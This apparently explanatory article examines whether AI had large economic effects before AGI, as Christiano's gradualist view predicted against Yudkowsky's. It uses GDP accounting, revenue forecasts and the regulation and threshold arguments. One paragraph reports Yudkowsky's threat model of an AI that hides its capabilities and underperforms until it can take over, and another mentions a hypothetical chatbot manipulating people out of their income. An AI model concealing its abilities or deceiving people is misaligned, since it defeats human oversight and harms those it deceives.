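# Did AI have a large economic impact before AGI, as gradualists predicted?

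## What is the dispute, and what would count as economic impact?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that humans do. Many researchers who think about its arrival expect it to transform the world, for good or ill, but they disagree about how much AI will affect the economy before then. Gradualists expect AI's abilities and economic effects to grow continuously, so that weaker systems make up a very large part of the economy by the time anyone builds AGI. Others expect weaker systems to stay economically minor until close to the end, partly because regulation and slow adoption limit their use, and then expect a sudden change.

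Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend), gave the best-known statement of the gradualist view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system would already change the world radically. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI since the 2000s, replied at length in a written exchange with Christiano in September 2021. He expected economic growth to stay around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, with no period of extraordinary growth first.

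Neither position is absolute. Christiano himself put the chance of a sudden break at about one in three, according to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The essay also explains why the dispute matters to people who worry about AI. If the gradualists are right, researchers can test systems a little weaker than humans and governments have time to react, but many competing companies and states will shape the outcome, with no single actor in control. If Yudkowsky is right, transformative AI will arrive while conventional wisdom still holds that it is decades away, and researchers will have to finish their safety work before they have a system to try it on.

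### The doubling test

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to transforming the world. Christiano proposed distinguishing slow takeoff from fast takeoff by world output, the total value of goods and services produced worldwide in a year. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the first one-year doubling, or an upheaval on that scale, happens without an earlier four-year doubling. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, because otherwise almost any takeoff with a one-year doubling would count as slow, since the four years containing that doubling would show a doubling too.

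Output that doubles in *n* years grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year, which is about 19% for a four-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. Christiano added a milder pair of milestones, an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, which correspond to annual growth of about 9% and 41%.

Recent growth is far below any of these. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) shows that world output grew by an average of 3.3% a year from 2008 to 2017 and by 3.4% in 2024. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that in October the fund put growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026. At 3.1% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Even at China's average of 8.3% a year between 2008 and 2017, doubling would take almost nine years. Guyana, where offshore oil production had just begun, did pass the four-year test, and the IMF's tables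 show its real output almost quadrupling from 2019 to 2023. But Guyana is a very small economy that sells to a very large world market, and the world as a whole has no outside buyers.

"Slow" is therefore an odd word for what Christiano predicted. His slow takeoff involves growth at about six times the present rate for four years, and he said AI would change the world sooner under it than under a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky disagreed, because he thought the slow path would start to climb only a little before the fast path peaked, and would itself peak later. Change would then come earlier relative to superintelligence, but not at an earlier date. He also rejected Christiano's description of a fast takeoff, in which annual growth leaps from 3% to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He thought nobody would ever record the 3,000%. But he accepted Christiano's test, provided that an AI dismantling the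 solar system within days counts as a one-year doubling, and he was confident that no four-year doubling would come first.

The test can be settled only once one of the two doublings has happened. As of December 2026 neither has, and the IMF's April forecast for growth in 2031 is 3.1%. Until then, the evidence is indirect and can show only whether AI's economic importance is growing as one side or the other would have expected. Critics also doubt that output is the right measure. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, for instance, describes a world in which AI improves gradually but remains too small a part of the economy to noticeably change total output until very late.

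### Where "pre-AGI" ends

The doubling test doesn't mention AGI, so applying it doesn't require a definition of AGI. Judging whether AI had a large impact before AGI does require one, and in late 2026 people disagree about what counts. AI models have proved famous theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, so judged by their best results, they have arguably reached AGI already. But they still fail at many ordinary jobs that a competent office worker or freelancer can do without much trouble, which suggests that they have not.

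One way around this is to measure the share of human jobs AI can do, rather than whether it has passed a threshold. This measure can account for a system that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at running a small office. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes the work of the forecaster Tom Davidson, who asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He estimated about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

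AGI keeps its strict meaning here, a system that can do essentially all human cognitive work, and "pre-AGI" covers every weaker system, including the strongest models of December 2026. This strict definition helps the gradualists because it counts more years and more revenue as pre-AGI. But it fits Yudkowsky's claim, which covered every system short of one powerful enough to get around human bureaucracy altogether. The definition also concerns what AI *can* do, while economic effects depend on what people use it for. The gap between the two is deployment friction: rules, habits, distrust, cost and the work of fitting a new tool into an old organization.

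### What each measure records

"Economically huge" could refer to several quantities, and the same event can move them in opposite directions. For example, a hypothetical bookkeeping firm sells $1,000 of work a week. It spends $200 on rent and supplies and $600 on 20 hours of labor, leaving $200 in profit. It then starts buying $100 of AI service a week, which lets it do the same work in ten fewer hours, saving $300 in wages.

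| Measure | Change in the first week |
|---|---|
| AI company's revenue | Up $100 |
| AI company's value added (sales minus what it buys from other firms) | Up $100, less what it pays for computing and power |
| Bookkeeping firm's value added | Down $100, from $800 to $700 |
| GDP | No change yet |
| Investment | None from this purchase; new servers for the AI company would count |
| Bookkeeping firm's value added per hour worked | Up from $40 to $70 |
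| Bookkeeping firm's profit | Up $200 |
| AI company's market value | Up by whatever investors now expect in extra future profit |

The GDP row is the surprising one. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) gives the World Bank's definition of GDP as the sum of value added, rather than sales, across all producers in a country, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies. The AI service is an input to bookkeeping, so the $100 increase in value added at the AI company and its suppliers is offset by a $100 decrease at the bookkeeping firm. GDP rises only if the freed workers produce something else. If they find jobs at their old wage, they add about $300 of output. Subtracting what the people and machines behind the AI service would otherwise have made, at most about $100, leaves a gain of $200 to $300. If a household buys the same service for its own use, however, the $100 is final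 consumption and enters GDP directly.

Adding up the revenues of AI companies also leads to double counting. Suppose an app maker sells an AI product for $100, pays $60 of that to the company whose model it uses, and the model company pays $40 to a cloud provider. Their combined revenue is $200, but their combined value added is $100, assuming the cloud provider buys nothing from other companies. The AI industry has many such layers, and a chip often passes through several companies' accounts before it is used to run a chatbot.

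Revenue can also understate what AI is worth to the people who use it. The bookkeeping firm would have paid up to $300 for a service that cost it $100, and it keeps the difference as profit. If its rivals buy the same service, competition will force them all to cut prices, and the $200 will go to their customers instead. The dollar value of bookkeeping sales then falls, even though firms do no less bookkeeping. The benefit is even harder to see when the AI is free. Someone who drafts a contract with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $300 is better off, but the chatbot's maker earns nothing and measured GDP is $300 lower, at least at first.

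Investment has the opposite weakness, since it counts toward GDP before anyone knows whether it will be useful. GDP also equals consumption plus investment plus government spending plus exports minus imports, according to a definition from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US government's national accounts office, reproduced by DatasetIQ. A new data center therefore counts in the quarter when a company builds it, even if it later stands idle. Such investment can noticeably raise reported growth. US output grew at an annualized 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from a first estimate of 3.4%, according to the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the revision to the AI building boom, software investment and consumer spending. Imports are subtracted from GDP,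 however, so a server bought from abroad raises investment but has no net effect on the total. One quarter of 4.3% growth also doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, who used 5% as a round number for business as usual.

Market value is even further from output. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many future years, so a company can be worth billions before it has sold anything, and GDP does not include any of that value.

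Productivity comes closest to what the gradualists had in mind, because it captures whether an economy gets more out of the same effort. Economists use two versions. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth in output that neither more labor nor more capital explains:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labor's share × growth in hours)

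If a country's output grows by 3% while hours worked stay flat, its labor productivity also grows by 3%. If its stock of machines and buildings grows by 6% and capital earns a third of national income, the extra capital accounts for two percentage points of that growth, and total factor productivity (TFP) rises by only 1%. An AI boom that consists mostly of building data centers could look like this, with workers producing more per hour mainly because they have more equipment. A boom in which firms reorganize around AI and get more from the labor and equipment they already have would raise TFP.

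### The size of the economy

The IMF and the World Bank both put world GDP at about $118 trillion in 2025, and the IMF's April projection for 2026 is $126.3 trillion. The IMF's 2026 figure for the United States is about $32.4 trillion, roughly a quarter of the total. One percent of GDP is therefore about $324 billion for the United States and $1.26 trillion for the world. A company with $100 billion in annual revenue has sales equal to 0.3% of US GDP or 0.08% of world GDP, before subtracting what it buys from others.

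These totals use market exchange rates, which suit comparisons with company accounts in dollars. The IMF also publishes totals at purchasing power parity, which adjust for lower prices in poorer countries and put world product for 2026 at $222.8 trillion. The usual 3% figure for world growth weights countries by their output at purchasing power parity. At market exchange rates, the forecast for 2026 is 2.6%. Dollar totals are also a poor measure of real growth, which is what the doubling test concerns. The rise from $118.2 trillion to $126.3 trillion is nearly 7%, but more than half of it comes from changes in prices and exchange rates.

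At 3.1% growth, the world adds about $4 trillion of output in a year. At the 19% growth the test requires, it would add $24 trillion in the first year, about three-quarters of the US economy, and $40 trillion in the fourth.

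## What did gradualists predict AI would earn and do before AGI?

Gradualism about AI is older than the doubling test. The economist Robin Hanson defended it against Yudkowsky in a 2008 blog debate. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies over decades or centuries, with no single moment when industrialization happened. His version is hard to check against today's AI companies because he expected the first humanlike AIs to be uploaded human brains, and machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. Christiano applied gradualism to machine learning instead, and made numerical predictions in 2021 and 2023.

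### The argument from slightly worse AI

*MIRI Conversations*, a commentary on the debate, traces the disagreement to Christiano's 2018 essay. Christiano argued that an extremely capable AI would be preceded by a slightly worse AGI, which would bring almost as much economic growth and military power. Because that earlier AGI would be so valuable, he expected someone to pay to build it as soon as they could. AI would therefore have been changing the economy for some time before the extremely capable AI arrived.

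Christiano supported the claim about payment with an example. Suppose a company can raise $100 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, he argued, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise $50 billion for an AI that could only transform the world, because the owner would collect six months of enormous profits. The argument works only if investors can see what is coming. Christiano thought they would, and he expected them to spend heavily on AGI directly rather than discover it by accident while working on something else.

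Human evolution seems to be a counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains similar to ours, but nothing like 90% of our technology. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology or doing science, so small changes to their brains could bring huge gains in those abilities. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, and will not leave an easy and very valuable improvement unused for long. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. The company's sales would jump when it opened one, but few companies make this mistake.

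Christiano answered other arguments for a sudden takeoff in much the same way. He argued that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. Current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, so there will be AI in between that takes an intermediate time. People will be adding little to a production process by the time they drop out of it completely, so their departure won't cause a leap in output. These replies are plausible, but none shows how long the intermediate stage lasts.

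### Does slightly worse mean slightly less valuable?

Hardly anyone disputes that weaker AI systems come before AGI, but people disagree about whether a small difference in ability leads to a small difference in economic effect.

That inference fails for some jobs. An AI agent that has to get 100 steps right in a row finishes about 90% of its jobs if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37%, and at 95% it finishes fewer than 1%. A drop in per-step accuracy that may look small to an engineer can therefore make the agent useless to a customer.

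This inference looks stronger for the economy as a whole, because jobs vary in length. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time can finish a ten-step job about 60% of the time, and someone may pay for that if a person can easily check the result. As reliability improves, longer jobs become worthwhile, so the total value of AI can rise fairly smoothly even though its value in any one job jumps. In 2021 Christiano added that individual AI projects would often make sudden gains, but that the best systems seldom would, because the people building them have already made the easy improvements.

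His main evidence was the history of technology. Computers, airplanes, trains and solar panels started out crude and became important only as an industry grew up around them. The Wright brothers' airplane, for example, had to get much better before it mattered economically. He thought nuclear weapons were the most extreme plausible precedent for AI, and even those took a wartime superpower years of work and, by his figures, tens of billions of dollars.

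The board game Go fits this history less well. Christiano estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year from 1980 to 2015. DeepMind's AlphaGo then beat the best human players, and its successor AlphaZero was far stronger still. Christiano at first thought AlphaZero was five or six years ahead of the trend, but revised this to about ten after recalculating. He attributed the jump to a lack of earlier investment, since hardly anyone had worked on Go before a large laboratory took it up, whereas he expected AGI to emerge from an industry that had already spent trillions. His prediction of smooth progress therefore depends on his prediction of heavy spending. He conceded that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if research spending rose from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

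Timing is also a problem, because takeoff can be fast even if, as Christiano said, every AI system has a slightly worse predecessor. Suppose AI's output doubles every year while the rest of the economy stays the same size. World output then doubles in four years only if AI starts at about 7% of the size of the rest of the economy, and by the end AI produces more than the rest combined. Now suppose AI starts at 1% and each doubling takes half as long as the one before (a year, then six months, then three months). AI then overtakes the rest of the economy in just under two years, with most of the growth in the last six weeks, and world output never goes through a four-year doubling first.

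For gradualists to be right, AI must have precursors and must also be a large part of the economy before it starts to speed up its own development dramatically. In 2021 Christiano described a case in which AI accelerates its own progress without earlier systems having had any effect on the physical economy, and called it unlikely but coherent. He also said his prediction would have been wrong if AI were doing something on the scale of enclosing the sun in solar collectors by 2025. His forecasts depend on the world having some years to put weaker AI to work.

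### The economy just before takeoff

For much of the September 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky asked Christiano what he expected to see first. Christiano's answers, some of them from a follow-up conversation a week later with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, give a rough picture of the world economy shortly before takeoff.

| Quantity | What Christiano expected before takeoff |
|---|---|
| Spending on automating AI research | Hundreds of billions of dollars at Google |
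| Research and development in AI and its hardware | Trillions of dollars, compared with about $110 billion a year in 2021 |
| Chip manufacturing | A massive expansion that bids up the price of inputs |
| AI company valuations | Speculative rises that pay for research worth a significant share of world product |
| AI revenue | "Probably in the trillions" |
| Google and its peers | 10–20% of the US economy; he put Google alone at 1% in 2021 |
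| Making computer hardware and software, including research | 10–20% of GDP by the time AI takes over its own improvement |
| Total cost of developing transformative AI | Around $10 trillion, including data centers and chip production |
| World economic growth | At least one year of 10% |

None of these predictions has a date. They describe what should happen before takeoff, whenever that is, so a year in which they don't come true doesn't refute them. Christiano thought the year of 10% growth was very likely, but admitted that it might come too late to help anyone decide who was right.

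Ten to 20% of the US economy is a large amount even by the standards of 2026, about $3.2 trillion to $6.5 trillion a year. It is unclear how Christiano measured Google's 1%. If he compared Google's sales with GDP, the figure overstates its share of output.

He expected investors to pay for most of the spending in the hope of future profit, so valuations and research budgets would grow before earnings did. He also thought AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year in revenue just from money that technology companies already spend on research. This revenue would make AI companies rich but add much less to world output, because it would replace other spending.

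The industries he expected to grow were mostly physical: factories, robots, semiconductors, solar panels, mining equipment, power lines and the many components of data centers. He left out housing and health care because he thought they would be too slow to matter at the start of explosive growth, whether takeoff was fast or slow. He also didn't expect steel production to grow, since manufacturers would put their new capacity into computers. Cotra similarly said that huge gains could come from research, manufacturing and shipping logistics, where regulation is mostly light and customers never see the AI.

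He expected robot cars and trucks to be everywhere, robots to halve the human labor in manufacturing, and warehouses to need half as many people as they did in 2021. He also expected AI to replace most of the brokers who negotiate shipping and to do most of the work in finance and loan processing. But he thought halving factory labor would raise GDP only modestly, so his predictions include big changes in particular industries that would hardly show up in national accounts. He would be surprised if the labor needed for a task fell a lot without a matching fall in the task's cost.

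Christiano also said that his view would be undermined by slow growth of AI overall, or by AI accomplishing far less in practice than it seemed technically able to do. For example, a system might pass a competently run Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the AI from a person) and still have little economic value. He would also have been surprised if Google largely automated its own work without much effect on the wider economy. He allowed for some gap between brilliance and usefulness, and in a later discussion he agreed that AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad well before it had a massive economic impact.

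Christiano's boldest prediction was that world output would double over a four-year period before certain technologies appeared. He named automated researchers that could run the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human help, and prototype factories that could build more factories in under two years. The prediction about researchers is especially at risk of being wrong, because a laboratory can build such a system on its own, while a four-year doubling needs the cooperation of most of the world's industries. But Christiano allowed that these technologies might appear at the beginning of the doubling, so someone who sees an automated researcher today may have to wait four years to find out whether Christiano was wrong.

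### Forecasts with dates

Christiano was also willing to bet on nearer-term forecasts, which are easier to check. In September 2021 he guessed that the value of Codex, a code-writing model OpenAI had just introduced, would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Starting from 2021, that implies less than $320 million in 2026. Later that year he guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year, and that its annual growth would be closer to doubling than to multiplying by ten. Doubling every year would make it worth about $3 billion in 2026.

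If AI coding tools earned almost nothing in 2026, Christiano's guesses would be too high, and AI would be less important than gradualists expected. If they earned many billions, his guesses would be far too low, but he would still be right that AI becomes economically important before AGI. A very steep rise would also cast some doubt on his prediction of smooth growth, because he expected almost all AI profits to come from areas that had been nearly as profitable a few years before. He thought it would be crazy for a company to spend $1 billion and then find itself earning $100 billion a year.

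His forecast about Nvidia, which designs the chips that many AI developers use, had a looser deadline. He estimated that Nvidia was charging ten times what its chips cost to make, and expected competitors such as Google to reduce that markup over the coming years. He said Nvidia's shares might still do well in a general AI boom, but would do worse than those of other companies that benefit from AI. He had made the same bet the previous year and lost, as his other semiconductor shares rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. He said this made him like the bet more for the following year.

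The Nvidia forecast tests Christiano's assumption that large profits quickly attract competitors. He doubted that anyone would leave a slightly worse AGI unbuilt because of this assumption. If one company can keep an enormous markup for years while everybody knows about it, competition is slower than he assumed, and a single developer could more easily get far ahead.

In 2023 he estimated total revenue from only very large, general deep-learning systems, the class that includes the models behind chatbots. He guessed that they would bring in around $1 billion that year and thought they were on track to reach $10 billion by 2025 or 2026, if not sooner. He also thought the technology of 2023 could plausibly earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year with no further progress and no changes in regulation.

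His long-run forecast had no date. On the slow-takeoff view, he wrote, annual revenue from general AI systems would grow to tens of trillions of dollars in the years before explosive growth, so automating the whole economy would look like a continuation of the trend. He suggested that the cost of running AI might be a better measure than revenue, since revenue depends on accounting. A company that uses its own model to design its own chips earns no revenue from that use, but it still pays for the computing.

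Going from $1 billion to $10 billion in two to three years means multiplying revenue by 2.2 to 3.2 each year. At that rate, revenue would reach $10 trillion between 2031 and 2035. Christiano didn't make that extrapolation, and growth could easily slow, but it shows how far his dated forecasts are from his undated ones. Ten billion dollars is less than 0.01% of world product, and someone who expects a fast takeoff could easily accept that forecast. They disagree with gradualists about whether AI gets from billions to trillions before AGI. Christiano conceded that even $10 trillion a year would not strictly rule out a fast takeoff, and that ruling it out would take about $100 trillion.

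### Other forecasters

Davidson's path from AI that can do 20% of human jobs to AI that can do all of them takes three years, so a gradual takeoff can still be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes early systems such as Codex speeding up AI research a little and later ones doing the vast majority of it, so the last stages take much less time than the first. This leaves little time for the four-year doubling of world output in Christiano's test. If the one-year doubling began as soon as AI could do every job, the four-year doubling would have to start at least a year before AI could do 20% of them. Someone can therefore expect AI's abilities to grow continuously and still doubt that a four-year doubling will come first.

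*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives two forecasts, by researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, of when annual GDP growth will pass 5%. Matthew Barnett's median estimate was 2035 to 2040. He based it on how quickly AI had mastered games, language and mathematics, and thought that more computing power and data might soon close the remaining gaps. A more cautious speaker said 2055 to 2060, because AI was still poor at acting independently, at common sense and at routine physical work. Even 5% growth is far below the rate needed for the economy to double in four years. Barnett's earlier date is still about a decade away, so ordinary GDP growth in 2026 is consistent with both forecasts.

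## Why did others expect pre-AGI AI to stay economically minor?

Yudkowsky agreed that weaker AI would come before AGI and that some of it would be impressive, but he doubted that governments and companies would let anyone do much with it. He made this case in a debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), where he mixed it with a separate argument about the nature of intelligence. The argument about intelligence would still apply if a country removed the laws that the argument about governments depends on.

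### An economy that runs on permission

Yudkowsky never set out the regulation argument step by step, but it amounts to this:

1. In most of the economy, getting permission to do something takes longer than working out how to do it.
2. AI weaker than AGI can help people work things out, but it can't get them permission.
3. World output is the sum of so many products, each with its own bottlenecks, that a breakthrough at one stage of one industry barely changes the total.
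4. World output will therefore stay near its trend until an AI is powerful enough to act without anyone's permission.

His main example was vaccines. He said scientists could already design one in a day but then spent years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that could design one in an hour would hardly help. As a hypothetical example, if design takes one day and everything else takes 300 days, an AI that designs vaccines instantly shortens the wait by a third of one percent. He also said that regulation accounts for most of the cost of aircraft and medical technology, and that building houses is illegal. These were quick remarks in a chat, and he gave no figures for them.

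Yudkowsky saw immigration policy as proof that rich countries will turn down enormous gains. "If doubling GDP is such a big deal, go open borders and build houses," he wrote, adding that it would be just as illegal for AIs to build them. Others also found this persuasive. *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, an online discussion of the economist's similar argument, mentions research suggesting that open borders could double world output, and one commenter called Dourado's argument a restatement of Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky thought that even flawless AI translation would leave some barriers to trade and foreign hiring in place, since not all of them involve language.

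The expectation that AI would stay economically minor before AGI depended largely on how actual governments behave, as self-driving cars illustrate. In a follow-up conversation with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky called a car that can handle 99% of road situations "economically almost worthless". But he added that if people could still build new cities, they could fence one off for such cars and make large gains. He found it plausible that a world with open borders, and without laws that restrict housing and medical supply, would double its output before AGI, though maybe not within four years. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he seriously thought that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car.

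Bitcoin was his example of an invention that got past the regulators. An earlier digital currency, e-gold, was already illegal, so a 10% better version would have been useless. Bitcoin held off regulators long enough to become worth a trillion dollars. He thought AGI would go much further, building its own economy instead of selling to ours. As science fiction, he also imagined a weaker AI changing the rules by persuading voters on Twitter to open borders and permit housing, which might double world output in four years.

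Christiano replied that the physical industries he expected to grow, such as factories, chips and solar panels, were still open to improvement. He said some places might refuse to build, but the whole world was unlikely to. Yudkowsky answered that the whole developed world rejects open borders, and that its regulators all make almost exactly the same mistakes.

Immigration is a poor precedent for factories, though. Many governments that restrict immigration compete to attract chip plants, and a single permissive country can sell chips and solar panels to all the others, but it can't export houses. Cotra also pointed out that Google already used machine learning to divide work among its chips without asking anyone's permission. Yudkowsky replied that this use would soon run out of room to grow and that coding tools could matter far more. But he guessed that ten times as many programmers wouldn't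 raise world output much, and admitted that he could easily be wrong.

The claim about bottlenecks holds up better against these replies than the claim about permission, because even fast growth in a small industry adds little to total output. If computer production is 2.5% of world output and quadruples, the total rises by only 7.5%. Yudkowsky used almost the same example, rounding the rise to 10%. But he said that such growth would feel to him like part of a fast takeoff, since more computers help to build better AI. So the two men could each have seen the same boom in chip manufacturing as support for his own view.

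### The threshold argument

Yudkowsky also argued that AI has to cross a threshold before it transforms anything. He thought Christiano was wrong to assume that an AI with 95% of the technology would have even 10% of the impact. He said that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and that no cryptocurrency that launched a year before Bitcoin handled a tenth as many transactions. He gave chimpanzees as another example, since they have most of what is in a human brain but have not made it a tenth of the way to the Moon.

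Nuclear reactors show how this can happen without any jump in the technology itself. If a chain reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, practically none are left after 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 times there are about 22 million. Yudkowsky thought that AI improving itself would behave like this. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the simpler example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, but going from 66 to 200 changes society completely, even though the rate of progress is the same.

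For AI, he thought the threshold was a core of general reasoning. Evolution selected human brains for making handaxes and outwitting other humans, and those brains turned out to be general enough to design nuclear power plants. He thought systems like GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had learned a huge number of shallow patterns without this core, and had very few applications because they were not quite right and not quite complete.

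He also argued that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to wait until it can hide everything, because its operators would catch it if it acted sooner. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, an AI that pretends to be less capable than it is would also contribute less to the economy, so growth would look disappointing until just before the takeover.

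Amazon and Bitcoin are weaker examples because they are about how customers divide among rivals, and one company can win almost all of a market that has itself grown gradually. Yudkowsky partly conceded this, writing that whole industries do sometimes make money on the way to their final technology if they can find a niche without too much regulation. This matters a lot for forecasting AI revenue, though Yudkowsky dismissed it because he thought everyone would still die. It means the threshold argument is mainly about the last step and allows a large industry before it. Chimpanzees and reactors better support a sudden last step, though neither shows that AI has such a threshold.

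The threshold argument also seems to make a prediction that people could check early. Christiano said that if a world-ending AI can come out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should sometimes come out of nowhere too. Yudkowsky replied that the company that ended the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but regulators would approve it for sale a few years too late. On this view, the absence of such products isn't evidence against the threshold argument, even though looking for them is the most obvious way to test it.

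The arguments do make different predictions in other places. If regulation were the only obstacle, AI would do very well wherever the law left it alone, and elsewhere it would have more and more proven abilities that people weren't allowed to use. Weak AI would disappoint its buyers even where it was legal if the only obstacle were the threshold, meaning that AI is nearly useless until it is general. High revenue in lightly regulated work would therefore count against the threshold argument but barely weaken the argument about regulation.

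### What Yudkowsky ruled out and what he allowed

Yudkowsky said that Christiano's picture of trillions of dollars in AI research and revenue sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. But he was less strict about particular cases, in the debate and in the follow-up a week later.

| Development before AGI | Yudkowsky's position in 2021 |
|---|---|
| World output doubles over four years | Will not happen |
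| Trillions in AI investment and revenue, from improvements across the economy | "Pretty darn prohibited" |
| An AGI project costs more than $50 billion | Not ruled out; weak evidence for Christiano |
| Spending on AGI reaches $10 trillion | Not absolutely ruled out, but perhaps 20 times likelier on Christiano's view |
| AI causes 10% world growth in a year | Not forbidden, but much more like Christiano's prediction |
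| A company gets ready to build a factory that can copy itself, including its chips and solar panels | Clearly Christiano's world |
| AI earns a trillion dollars somewhere regulators fail to stop it | Imaginable, but not what he expected |
| AI companions become a $100 billion industry | Possible by about 2031 |
| Many countries approve self-driving cars | Possible by about 2031 |
| Superhuman translation makes a lot of money for six months | Possible, but would not double world output |
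| Coding tools stagnate for five years, or make a massive leap within two and spread to lots of programmers | Neither would be very surprising |

He ruled out improvement across the whole economy but left room for large sums in a few places. His trillion-dollar exception was a chatbot that talks hundreds of millions of susceptible people into giving away much of their income before regulators can stop it. Because that exception is so large, we can learn little about whether he was right from total AI revenue unless we also know who is paying and for what.

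Coding is the exception most relevant to what came later. When Christiano proposed betting on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a jump in income, he would pick "a relatively unregulated industry like Codex" or AI companions. He was reluctant to bet, and warned that competition could keep the earnings from coding tools far below their value to users. But he named the exception in advance, so it would be unfair to count a sudden boom in coding revenue as a failed prediction.

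His prediction about investment was less hedged. He said that the main way for AI investment to rise rapidly was for AI to make huge profits that bureaucrats couldn't effectively prohibit, as Bitcoin mining had. Christiano expected people to invest largely because they hoped for future profits. Enormous investment in AI that is still losing money would fit Christiano's view much better, whatever regulators are doing.

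### Could the economy have proved him wrong?

Yudkowsky complained that world output was never his measure. Caring about it felt "pretty alien" to him, and he guessed that doubling the amount of computer hardware might bring the end only about three months closer. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* supports him, arguing that AI could take over before GDP accelerates at all. If so, normal GDP growth is no reason to think powerful AI is far away. But Yudkowsky did predict that output would stay near its trend, so it is reasonable to check that prediction even if he didn't find it interesting.

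Christiano had the opposite complaint, that Yudkowsky's model predicted crazy things at the end and nothing crazy beforehand, so he couldn't tell what it ruled out. He offered to bet on almost anything, including the economic value of coding models after two, five and ten years, and suggested that Yudkowsky ought to find the steady rise of AI companies surprising. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know much about the period before the end, and that for the next few years both of them would mostly extend existing trends. He did predict that AI would take less and less time to go from its first success at a narrow task to beating the best humans at it, but he was predicting AI's abilities rather than its economic impact.

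The complaint is only partly fair, since Yudkowsky did predict that AI would not earn trillions in revenue and that there would be no four-year doubling. But while a huge AI industry could be evidence against his view, a small one would do little to support it, because someone who thinks AI is overrated and harmless would also have predicted a small industry. He also could never collect on a bet that growth stays normal until the world ends.

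### Other reasons to expect small sums

Some people expected little revenue from AI even though they predicted neither that regulation would hold it back nor that a sudden takeoff was coming. One was Robin Hanson, the economist who had defended gradualism against Yudkowsky in 2008. He bet that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, according to *Will Robin Hanson win a bet*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. The 360 forecasters who answered ultimately gave him a 0.1% chance of winning. He lost, as OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024 alone. The company expected more than $13 billion for 2025, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *17 predictions for AI in 2026*.

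Hanson's bet shows that someone can be a gradualist and still expect very little revenue in the first few years. An important technology can take a long time to pay off. Factories, for example, needed decades to reorganize around electricity. The lost bet is evidence against Hanson's forecast of early AI revenue, but not against the idea that later growth will be gradual.

Others thought the models weren't useful. The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, admits that in his talks from about 2018 to 2021 he treated language models as fun toys with no practical use, except perhaps for narrow tasks such as translation. He kept this view even after GPT-3. Carlini studied these models for a living, so his mistake suggests that their commercial value was hard to foresee, even for researchers who worked on them. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's doubt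 that investors would recognize the path to AGI early and pay for every step of it.

The economist Bryan Caplan relied instead on the record of other technologies. In *AI Bet!*, he wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that ChatGPT had just got a D on his labor economics exam. A high failure rate is a reasonable starting estimate for an invention nobody has paid for yet, but it is much less informative once customers spend billions of dollars a year on it.

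## How much was machine learning worth before chatbots?

Companies earned money from machine learning (programs that learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules) long before anyone paid for a chatbot. In the 2010s they used it mostly to make predictions inside products they already sold. Search engines predicted which pages would answer a query, video services predicted what a viewer would watch next, and ad sellers predicted who would click. Customers rarely bought these predictions separately, so company accounts don't show how much money the predictions earned.

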